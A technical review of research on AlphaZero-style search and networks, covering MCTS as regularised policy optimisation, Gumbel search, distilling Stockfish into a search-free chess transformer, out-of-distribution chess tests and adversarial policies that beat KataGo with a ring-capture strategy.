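The new policy head's advantage over T82's is harder to judge. Its rating is 55 points above T82's 2,292, but Monroe and Chalmers based it on 1,000 games against a single opponent. Published ratings for AlphaZero's two heads differ by much more than 55 points. Monroe and Chalmers give 1,620 and 1,853 and credit these to Ruoss and colleagues, whose table has 1,777 and 1,992. The lower figures probably come from an earlier version of that paper.

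Better networks also make the search better. *Chessformer* (2026) compares versions of Leela that use a transformer with 191 million parameters against versions that use a convolutional network with 195 million. In 2,000 games between them at three time limits, with both sides using search, the transformer versions were consistently more than 100 Elo stronger. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish, another leading engine, had improved it by about 46 Elo in a similar test.

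### Why copying does not close the gap

The first Hex student could catch up with its teacher because the teacher stayed the same. In AlphaGo Zero, the next teacher incorporates every improvement in the student. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for following this process exactly.

They show that the shares of visits approximate the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all probability distributions $y$ over the moves, it asks for the one that maximises

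$$\sum_a y(a)\,\bar v(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{n}}{m+n},$$

where $m$ is the number of legal moves and $n$ the number of simulations. The first part is the expected value of playing according to $y$. The second is a penalty for leaving the network's policy $q$. AlphaGo Zero's designers did not derive their move-selection score from this problem, but Grill and colleagues prove that the score always picks the move for which one more visit would raise the objective fastest. (They count one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero.)

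Once there are more simulations than legal moves, $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. A short search therefore stays close to the network's opinion and a long one depends mostly on the values it has found. The solution is

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda\, q(a \mid s)}{\alpha - \bar v(s,a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take three moves to which the network gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose B is actually the best, with a value of 0.1 against 0 for the other two, and let $c = 1$.

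| Simulations | $\lambda$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (network) | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

If the next network copies the 100-simulation target perfectly and another 100-simulation search starts from there, B's share rises to 0.75, then to 0.87 after one more round. Repeated copying lets a series of short searches achieve the effect of a long one, which is how the network gets so strong.

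The process stops when the search leaves the policy unchanged ($y = q$). By the same formula, this happens only if every move to which the network gives any probability has the same value. To match its own search, the network would have to meet this condition in all the positions that matter, and it doesn't, for several reasons.

One is the network's limited capacity, which the example ignored by assuming perfect copying. Silver and colleagues describe training as projecting the search's policy back onto the functions the network can represent. The next search can examine a given position directly and restore whatever the projection lost there.

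The values also change from round to round. When a better network evaluates the positions at the end of each line of search, the search can detect previously missed differences between moves. The network then has to learn a harder target than the one it has just learned.

Some questions in Go also suit step-by-step calculation better than a single pass. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps escaping, sometimes across the entire board, and the outcome can depend on a stone that was far away at the start. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. The reason may be that ladders require a long calculation, though they did not test this.

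The gap varies by task. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* examined MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. Across simulated control tasks, Atari games, puzzles and 9×9 Go, planning was more useful during training, for computing targets and generating data, than for choosing actions afterwards. The large gaps in full-size Go and chess may be typical only of tasks that depend heavily on exact lookahead.

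### When the search is too short to teach

So far, the search has played better than the network it starts from. With few simulations it may not, and the network then learns to copy a target no better than its own policy.

Grill and colleagues give three reasons. When the search finds a strong continuation, it needs many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it. Each move's share of the visits is also coarse, since five simulations can only divide the visits into fifths. And moves the search never tried get no share, even if they are good.

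To test this, they replaced the visit counts in a small version of MuZero with the exact solution $y$. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the change helped a great deal with 5 simulations per move, and most of the benefit came from using $y$ as the training target. With 50 simulations, the new target made no noticeable difference. Using $y$ to choose moves inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still get few visits, still gave a smaller gain.

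*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) shows that the search target can be worse than the network's own policy. Suppose three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that spends two simulations on the two most probable moves and then picks one of them earns 0, and a student trained on that choice learns to avoid the only winning move. Without noise at the root, AlphaZero's selection score would also spend its first two simulations on those moves, and would reach the third move only on the fourth simulation. The noise may lead the search to the winning move by chance, but it can also worsen a policy that was already good.

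Their remedy is to choose the moves to examine at random, by adding a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability. The move with the highest total is then an exact random draw from the network's policy, and the top $n$ moves are a random draw of $n$ different moves. The search evaluates those $n$ moves, adds to each one's total a term that increases with the value it found, and picks the move with the highest new total.

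This cannot do worse than the network on average, provided the values are correct. For any set of random numbers, the $n$ moves include the one the network alone would have drawn. Adding the value term either keeps that move or replaces it with one of at least equal value. In the example, two simulations include the winning move 49% of the time, so if the values have enough weight, the average result rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.49.

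The training target also changes. Moves that the search did not visit now receive the average value under the network's policy, so they are no longer penalized for being unvisited.

On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the modified version learned reliably with two. Each setting had only two training runs, but the difference is large. On full-size Go and chess with 400 simulations, the modified version was no worse than MuZero, and Danihelka and colleagues say that AlphaZero already works well with many simulations.

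Poor targets are therefore unlikely to explain much of AlphaGo Zero's gap. It ran 1,600 simulations to choose among at most 362 moves, or more than four for each possible move. In Ms. Pac-Man, fewer than three simulations per action were enough to make the visit counts as good a target as the exact solution. The comparison is rough, because the number of simulations needed also depends on how accurate the network already is.

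### When the two heads disagree

The loss doesn't require the policy and value heads to agree. The policy head can put most of its probability on a winning move while the value head rates the position as lost. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues studied this disagreement in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), using Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the researchers could check the value head against the true result.

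In ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, AlphaZero soon learned to play perfectly with search. Its value head still made large errors that were not visible in its games with search, mostly in positions that had rarely or never come up in training. Some of these errors were confident predictions of a loss in won positions.

To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the value head into a second policy. This policy gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{v_a}$, where $v_a$ is the value head's estimate after the move. The disagreement is the KL divergence from the program's usual policy, based on visit counts, to this one.

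They then made two changes to training. For some moves in self-play, the program used the value-based policy instead of the search, so that both had to work. They also trained the program on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing for each position the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the two changes together halved disagreement and lowered the average value error on unfamiliar positions from 1.44 to 0.64. The error is the squared difference from the true result, so its maximum is 4.

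The other two games have too many positions to check them all. Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the move its search ranked lowest, which led to rarely explored positions. They collected endgame positions where the value head's error exceeded 1.

| | 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions collected | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Value error, modified training | 1.20 | 1.29 |
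| Disagreement, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| Disagreement, modified training | 0.327 | 0.425 |

These positions favour the new method because the researchers selected them for AlphaZero's mistakes. However, on the 4×4 board, three separately trained AlphaZero networks all failed on the collected positions, so chance errors in a single network don't fully explain the failures.

The disagreement figures are harder to interpret than the value errors because values lie between −1 and 1, which prevents the value-based policy from being very decisive. If one of five moves wins and the other four lose, a perfect value head gives the winning move a probability of only 0.65. A perfect policy head that always plays that move has a divergence of 0.43 from the value-based policy, so two flawless heads would appear to disagree about as much as those of the modified Connect Four program did. This may explain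 why, unexpectedly, a version of AlphaZero trained from random starting positions in Tic-Tac-Toe had no large value errors but showed more disagreement than the standard version. A fall in the measure could come from better agreement or from a less decisive policy.

The errors in the value head are the sounder finding. They also matter when the program searches, because the search averages the value head's estimates to choose moves. If a whole region of the game is unfamiliar, a longer search may collect many estimates that are wrong in the same direction. Grupen and colleagues suggest that such errors cause strong Go programs to lose to opponents trained to beat them, but their experiments used small networks on small boards and did not test that link.

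## Stockfish copied into a transformer that plays without search

AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to match a teacher that improved whenever the network did. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this by copying Stockfish 16, a chess engine that stayed the same throughout training. Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning rather than MCTS. It searches sequences of moves, assuming each side will choose its best option, and skips those that cannot affect the decision. A small, fast neural network evaluates the positions at the end of the sequences. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites computer-chess ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

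### Fifteen billion labels

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the value of each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken 8,864 days to compute one after another. They published the dataset as ChessBench.

Stockfish gives its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula from Lichess turns a score of $c$ centipawns into a win percentage:

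$$W = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a 59% win probability, three pawns to 75% and ten pawns to 97.5%. The researchers divided the 0% to 100% range into 128 equal bins and trained transformers to predict each value's bin, using cross-entropy loss. They also spread each label over neighbouring bins, so that the loss is smaller when the network predicts a nearby bin than a distant one. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that with such labels, the largest network closed the puzzle-solving gap to AlphaZero running 400 simulations.

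That network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It reads a position as 77 characters, which give the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and move counters. Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets:

- **Move value.** The network receives a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's win percentage for that move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value.
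- **Position value.** The network receives only a position. To play, the program evaluates the position after each legal move, as the value-head versions of AlphaZero and Leela did.
- **Best move.** This is behavioural cloning. The network predicts the move to which Stockfish gave the highest value, and the program plays the move with the highest probability.

The main experiments used move values, so the student needs one pass of the network for each legal move, or about 30 in a typical position. It plays without search in that the program never generates a later position, and the network estimates each move's consequences from the current board. In a timing test, the 270-million-parameter student took 57 milliseconds per position and its teacher took about 1,525. Leela's search with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds, about twice as long as the student, but was 559 Elo points stronger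 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The student therefore tests how much of a search a network can learn, but would make a poor practical engine.

The comparison of targets used a small network with 9 million parameters and data from one million games. The last column gives the results with each version limited to 40 million labels.

| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of labels |
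|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Position value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Move values have an advantage when the number of games is fixed because each position supplies about 30 of them. With equal numbers of labels, the two value targets are about equally good, but the best-move student is still about 250 points weaker, even though its labels take the most computation to produce. Stockfish has to evaluate every legal move to find the best one, and the label keeps only the identity of that move.

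In the Hex experiments, too, training on visit counts produced a stronger student than training on chosen moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap, but they did not try it. Part of the gap may also arise because the value-based students run the network about 30 times per turn, while the best-move student runs it once. The position-value and best-move students are less than two points apart in the agreement column but almost twelve apart on puzzles, so the puzzle result could not have been predicted from agreement.

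Giving Stockfish half a second per label instead of a twentieth did not help the small student, whose puzzle score went from 84.0% to 83.3%. The variety of positions mattered a lot more. ChessBench contains each position once, however often it came up in play. Sampling positions as often as they occurred in real games lowered the puzzle score from 83.3% to 49.9%, presumably because much of the training was then on the same few openings.

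A training target can also include more of the teacher's calculation. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter language model to name the engine's best move, and another to write out the engine's best line, four to six half-moves long, with the expected change in score. They then trained both versions further with rewards for good answers. Both reached about the same strength, but the best-move version wrote reasoning inconsistent with the move it chose. The best-line version's reasoning matched its moves, and its training was more stable.

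### How much of Stockfish is missing

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on the full dataset and entered them in the tournament that also included AlphaZero and Leela.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2,025 ± 18 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million | 2,259 ± 16 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million | 2,299 ± 15 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 ± 18 | 99.8% |
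| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 ± 23 | 100.0% |

The largest student is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of 8.5% against the teacher. It fails about 460 of the 10,000 puzzles, while the teacher fails about 20. Memorisation can't explain the student's successes, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data.

The teacher is a weakened version of Stockfish. It spends as long on an obvious blunder as on the best move, because the dataset had to include a value for both. Stockfish is 224 Elo points stronger when it has about the same total time but can concentrate it on promising moves.

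It is unclear what would close the gap. Going from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 points. At that rate, the student would need about ten more doublings, or a network about a thousand times larger, but this is a crude extrapolation from two measurements with sizeable margins of error. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a different architecture might be needed instead.

Monroe and Chalmers provide some support for this. Their chess-specific transformer was 48 points stronger than the student and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from choosing each move in a single pass, by playing the policy head's first choice, while they count 20 passes for the student. Each pass takes only about 40% less computation. Their network also learned from Leela's games, not from Stockfish, so the comparison doesn't show that the same architecture would copy Stockfish more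 closely.

*Chessformer* criticises the student's input, which lays the 64 squares out in a line. It argues that the student's position encoding weakens the connection between opposite corners, although a bishop can cross between them in one move. But Ruoss and colleagues describe a position encoding that the network learns during training, which need not have this effect.

The student is further from searching programs in playing strength than its puzzle scores suggest. It solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.4% against 95.6%) but is 171 Elo points weaker in the tournament. The mismatch is more extreme in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, where training a Leela network further on puzzles alone gave the largest tactical improvement in the study but lowered its playing strength by about 260 Elo points. Unlike puzzle positions, most positions in a game have no tactic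 to find.

### Repetition and forced mates

Two of the student's weaknesses would remain even if it learned to predict the same labels perfectly from the same input.

In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The student's input contains the current position and a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, but not the earlier positions. If the student is winning and its opponent keeps giving check, the same position may recur. Apart from the move counters, the input is the same each time, so the student will probably give the same reply, and the opponent can claim a draw. The training labels do not account for repetition because Stockfish evaluated each position in isolation.

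To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program check whether a move would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, replace the network's estimate for that move with 50%, the value of a draw. The student then avoids the repetition when it is winning and takes the draw when it is losing. The check covers only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the game into a position where every alternative to repeating is bad. Networks that receive earlier positions are better placed to avoid this. For example, the Leela version in *Chessformer* takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one.

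The other weakness is in how Ruoss and colleagues labeled forced wins. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. They converted all of these reports to 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five have the same label. By the formula above, any advantage of more than about 13 pawns also falls into the same top bin.

In a game against a human opponent, the 9-million-parameter student had a knight check that forced mate in three but played a different one that forced mate in five. That still wins with correct follow-up, but the student keeps no record of its plan between turns. On the next turn it again rates several moves near 100% and may pick one that belongs to a different plan. Each choice keeps the win available, yet mate can stay several moves away indefinitely, and every extra move is another chance for a real mistake.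 If each extra move had a 1% chance of spoiling the win, 30 extra moves would spoil it about a quarter of the time.

To fix this, the program runs a check with Stockfish whenever the network gives each of its top five moves a win probability above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The network's results in full games therefore include some help from a search engine, though only in positions that were already overwhelmingly won.

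Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to predict both the values of the moves and the move Stockfish would finally choose, including how it breaks ties. The model can therefore finish won games without calling Stockfish during play. The deliberation needed to choose between equally valued winning moves happens during training, like the rest of Stockfish's work.

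A little search does not fix either weakness. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained a chess engine on 5 million ChessBench positions and had it search up to five half-moves ahead. In one game against Stockfish, it reached a winning endgame but allowed a draw by repetition. In another game, it had many winning continuations for several moves in a row and still drew. If a mate in one and a mate in twenty both count as a 100% chance of winning, a search that compares them a few moves later still does not favor the shorter one.

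### Human and computer opponents

On Lichess, the largest student reached a blitz rating of 2,895 in 174 games against humans and 2,299 in 228 games against bots. On a single scale, a difference of 596 points would mean an expected score of 3% for the weaker player, yet this is the same network. (The 2,299 in the tournament table is not independent confirmation of the lower figure. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the tournament's scale by giving this student its rating against bots.)

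They offer three explanations:

- Humans tend to resign in hopeless positions, while bots play on and give the student time to mishandle its win.
- Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups form nearly separate rating pools and their numbers may not be comparable.
- The student makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably.

The Stockfish patch should have limited the effect of resignations, at least in the most clearly won positions. Separate pools could account for a difference of any size, but the available games aren't enough to measure their actual effect. Tactical mistakes are the explanation with the most direct evidence. Chess masters who reviewed the student's games found that, in most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. They described an aggressive style, with sacrifices that set the opponent difficult problems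 even when they were not objectively sound. In one game against a human, the student sacrificed a piece in a way that Stockfish evaluates as unsound, and won because the opponent made a mistake six moves later that Stockfish would have been unlikely to make.

Ruoss and colleagues described the student's play against humans as grandmaster level, based on its rating of 2,895. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids that term for networks of this kind. Online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and no one has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours to think. The teacher also has no rating against humans, so the remaining gap between student and teacher is known only for computer opponents.

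None of these opponents had trained specifically to beat the student. The student chooses its moves deterministically after the first five moves of a game. The researchers added a little randomness to those first five to prevent simple exploits through repeated play, but they acknowledge that a persistent opponent might still find weaknesses.

### Legal moves on boards that never occurred in training

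The puzzle results show that the student can handle new positions, but those positions still come from ordinary games. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested positions that differ from the training data in known ways. They trained their own 270-million-parameter network by behavioural cloning on ChessBench's best-move labels, so it runs once per turn. Unlike Ruoss and colleagues, they did not restrict it to legal moves.

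Before training, the researchers removed every position that can only arise after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. In these positions, a player has more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens for White, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. They made up only 0.43% of the data. The researchers then tested the model on such positions, along with rearranged starting positions and artificial boards on which White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks. They judged its moves by comparing them with those chosen by the newer Stockfish 17.

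| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
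| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The student rarely makes illegal moves, even on the most artificial boards. On the puzzles with removed features, it made four illegal moves in 1,000, all with a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields the king from attack. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of these puzzles, so the student usually handled pins correctly.

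Even when the average rate of legal moves is high, errors can accumulate over a whole game. Mészáros and colleagues found that 99.92% of moves were legal in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde, a variant described below. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3%, 23% and 81% of games respectively.

An average over ordinary positions can also miss errors that someone deliberately provokes. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, generated sequences of valid moves chosen to make chess models predict an illegal one. None of the many models they tested was fully reliable, although some training methods and datasets helped a lot. Their models have to work out the position from a list of moves, which is harder than reading it directly, so the result may not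 carry over to copies of Stockfish.

Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret than legality. On a sample of 100 ordinary positions, Stockfish 17 agreed with the training labels only 63% of the time. A perfect copy of the labels would therefore score about 63% on such positions, so the student's 56.3% is closer to the limit than a comparison with 100% suggests.

Agreement also falls when there are several good moves. A starting position allows at most 20 legal moves, or about 12 excluding single-square pawn moves, which strong players seldom choose first. Many of these are reasonable, so a student can play well without matching Stockfish's first choice. The 88.8% in the top ten is not impressive, because picking at random from those 12 moves would reach about 83% if they included all of Stockfish's top ten.

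Still, the student failed to adapt its openings. On the 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares 72% of the time, while Stockfish did so 28% of the time and spread its other choices over many moves. The student seems to have carried over opening habits from standard chess even though the pieces behind the pawns had changed.

The low agreement in positions with extra pieces is also ambiguous. A player with three queens can usually win in many ways, and when several moves tied at the maximum value, ChessBench labeled one of them as best arbitrarily. The student was trained to copy those arbitrary labels in the won positions in its training data. On the boards full of knights and rooks, White often has 60 or more legal moves by a rough count, so 2.0% and 13.8% are about what random legal moves would achieve. Several moves may win equally quickly on those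 boards too.

Puzzles avoid most of this ambiguity because Lichess selects positions where every move but the best one is considerably worse. On puzzles with the removed features, the student agreed with Stockfish's first choice only three points less often than on ordinary ones. It found the complete solution to 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, a difference of this size could just about be due to chance. The unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which may have hidden a somewhat larger drop.

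### Chess960 and Horde

Whole games are a harder test, because the student must handle the positions its own moves lead to. In Chess960, or Fischer random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but the goal is the same. Ruoss and colleagues had tested their 9-million-parameter student in this variant on Lichess. It was rated 1,539 against bots, compared with 2,054 in standard chess.

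Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between their student and five weakened versions of Stockfish, at skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Each pair of players met 100 times. They also included Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish can't play Horde because it can only play for checkmate, so the student faced five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a program built for chess variants.

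| Game | Student's place out of 6 | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% |
| Horde | 6th | 15% |

The student was rated 105 Elo points above the average of its five opponents in standard chess, but 132 points below it in Chess960. It evidently had trouble with the unusual middlegames. Poor opening moves can't be the direct cause of the drop, since a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game. The Horde result is on a different scale because the opponents were different programs.

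The student had never seen Horde, so its losses are not surprising. According to the table of results, it won 31 of 250 games with White and 45 of 250 with Black. (Mészáros and colleagues' text gives 76 wins with Black, but 76 is the total for both colours and the only figure that fits the 15% score.) Black's advantage in Horde is enough to explain why the student did better with that colour, since Black also won 61% of the games the Fairy-Stockfish players played against each other. Mészáros and colleagues see the difference as a sign of adaptation, because Black's goal is new to the student.

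On Lichess, however, the student's rating did not drop from standard chess to Chess960. It reached 1,550 ± 45 in fast games of standard chess, 1,571 ± 51 in Chess960 and 1,178 ± 68 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues attribute this to humans' heavy reliance on patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both standard chess and Chess960. Shuffling the starting pieces weakens human players too, so the student's rating among them can stay the same while its play gets worse.

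This explanation is plausible, and it fits the sharp drop that Ruoss and colleagues found against bots. But the Lichess games can't confirm it, because the student faced different kinds of opponents in the two variants. Humans played 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent was rated 1,572 in standard chess and 2,041 in Chess960. A player rated 1,571 would be expected to score about 6% against opponents rated 2,041, but the student scored 30% in Chess960, so either its opponents' ratings must have varied widely or its own rating had not settled. Lichess also rates each variant separately. Relative to the other players of each variant, the student ranked slightly lower in Chess960 (better than 42.9% of them) than in standard chess (better than 48.5%).

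The standard rating may be too low as well. This student had no patch for repetition, and 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess were draws, against 14% in Chess960 and 5% in the standard-chess tournament. Mészáros and colleagues attribute the many draws on Lichess to threefold repetition. If the student had winning positions in many of those games, its standard rating understates how well it otherwise played, and the drop in Chess960 is larger than the ratings indicate. A cleaner test would have the same humans and bots play the student in both games.

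On balance, the rules of chess carried over to unfamiliar positions better than strategy did. Most of the rules apply to one piece at a time, so a network that has learned how a knight moves can use that on boards it has never seen. Pins are harder because they depend on how several pieces line up, and they caused all the illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles. The value of a move depends on the whole position and on what both players can do next. Stockfish recalculates this value for each position, while the student estimates it from positions it has learned. The student's estimates were good in puzzles where an extra queen left familiar tactics intact, but much worse when the starting arrangement or the goal of the game had changed.

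## Go networks against opponents trained to beat them

None of the Stockfish copies' opponents had practised against them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first posted November 2022) describes a harder test, in which the researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo has a policy head and a value head and learns in the same way as AlphaZero. The trained opponent won almost every game against KataGo, although it loses to beginners.

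### Training the opponent

The researchers froze KataGo's network and trained a much smaller network to play against it. The smaller network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers let themselves run KataGo's network on any position, but not use its weights directly.

The opponent also searches, with 600 simulations per move. When its search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it draws a move from KataGo's policy head, so the opponent plans against the moves KataGo's network tends to play, including the bad ones.

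A random network would lose nearly every game to a strong program and have little to learn from, so the opponent began training against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough (at first 50% of games, later 75%), it moved on to a stronger version, and finally to the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

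### A ring of stones

In Go, stones stay where the players put them. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

The trained opponent first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group, and its stones form a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the opponent builds a wider ring around KataGo's. It then fills the remaining liberties of KataGo's ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

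A human player could easily prevent this, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the opponent began to surround KataGo's stones at move 74, and KataGo could have saved them at any time before move 189. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

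KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would keep circulating, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. The researchers found some evidence that the ring shape matters. Changing the colour of one stone can break a ring while leaving the best moves the same and the score almost unchanged, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This fits Wu's explanation but doesn't show that the network counts liberties more than once.

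Apart from this one strategy, the opponent plays badly. A novice on the team beat it, and in over 2,300 games on a public Go server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. It still beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's high Elo rating therefore did not predict these defeats.

The weakness also appears in two other programs that the best humans almost never beat. Without further training, the opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. The team's Go expert learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

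### Win rates by amount of search

The researchers then varied how much KataGo searched before each move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that with 128 simulations per move, KataGo already plays better than any human. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search clearly helps, since the drop in the trained opponent's win rate from 97.3% to 72% is far too large to be chance. The last two rows differ by only five wins (41 versus 36), which could easily be luck.

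The win rates don't show why search helps. The opponent plans as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions may get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches longer, without evaluating them any better. To separate these effects, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The researchers then searched those positions for longer. The search ranked a winning move first in two of the ten with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000.

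These games were against an earlier version of the opponent, which had trained only against searches of up to 256 simulations. The final version wins in a way that is harder for the search to detect. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million simulations, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in 25 games from the earlier matches. If three moves are plausible at each turn, searching two moves further means checking nine times as many sequences.

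The researchers also examined five positions from games that KataGo, using a million simulations, had lost to the final version. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Because these positions come from lost games, they don't show how often such a long search would fail. But a billion simulations is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments. Wang and colleagues conclude that more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary advances in hardware.

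### A student's error and a shared error

The team's first trained opponent had exploited a different weakness, which a small amount of search removed. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo was trained on, an area doesn't count for a player if enemy stones remain in it, even stones that could not avoid capture. The opponent left such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and the opponent passed too and won. This worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network without search. With 8 simulations per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games this way, and with 32 or more, the opponent could no longer exploit the weakness.

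Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that human players would remove the dead stones before scoring, so KataGo had won these games by any realistic standard. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Either way, the passing attack shows how a search can correct its network. The value head was also wrong in 250 of these games, putting KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move when KataGo won only three of them. But two passes end the game, and the search then uses the real result instead of the value head's estimate. A search that looks two moves ahead can therefore find that passing loses.

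In the ring attack, the capture that decides the game is many moves away, so most simulations stop before it, at positions where the same value head still rates KataGo as winning. According to the formula of Grill and colleagues, a search leaves the policy unchanged if every move has the same value. If the network gives the saving move a probability of 1% and the value head rates all moves equally, that move gets about 1% of the visits, whether the search runs a hundred simulations or ten thousand. The values begin to differ only when some simulations reach the capture.

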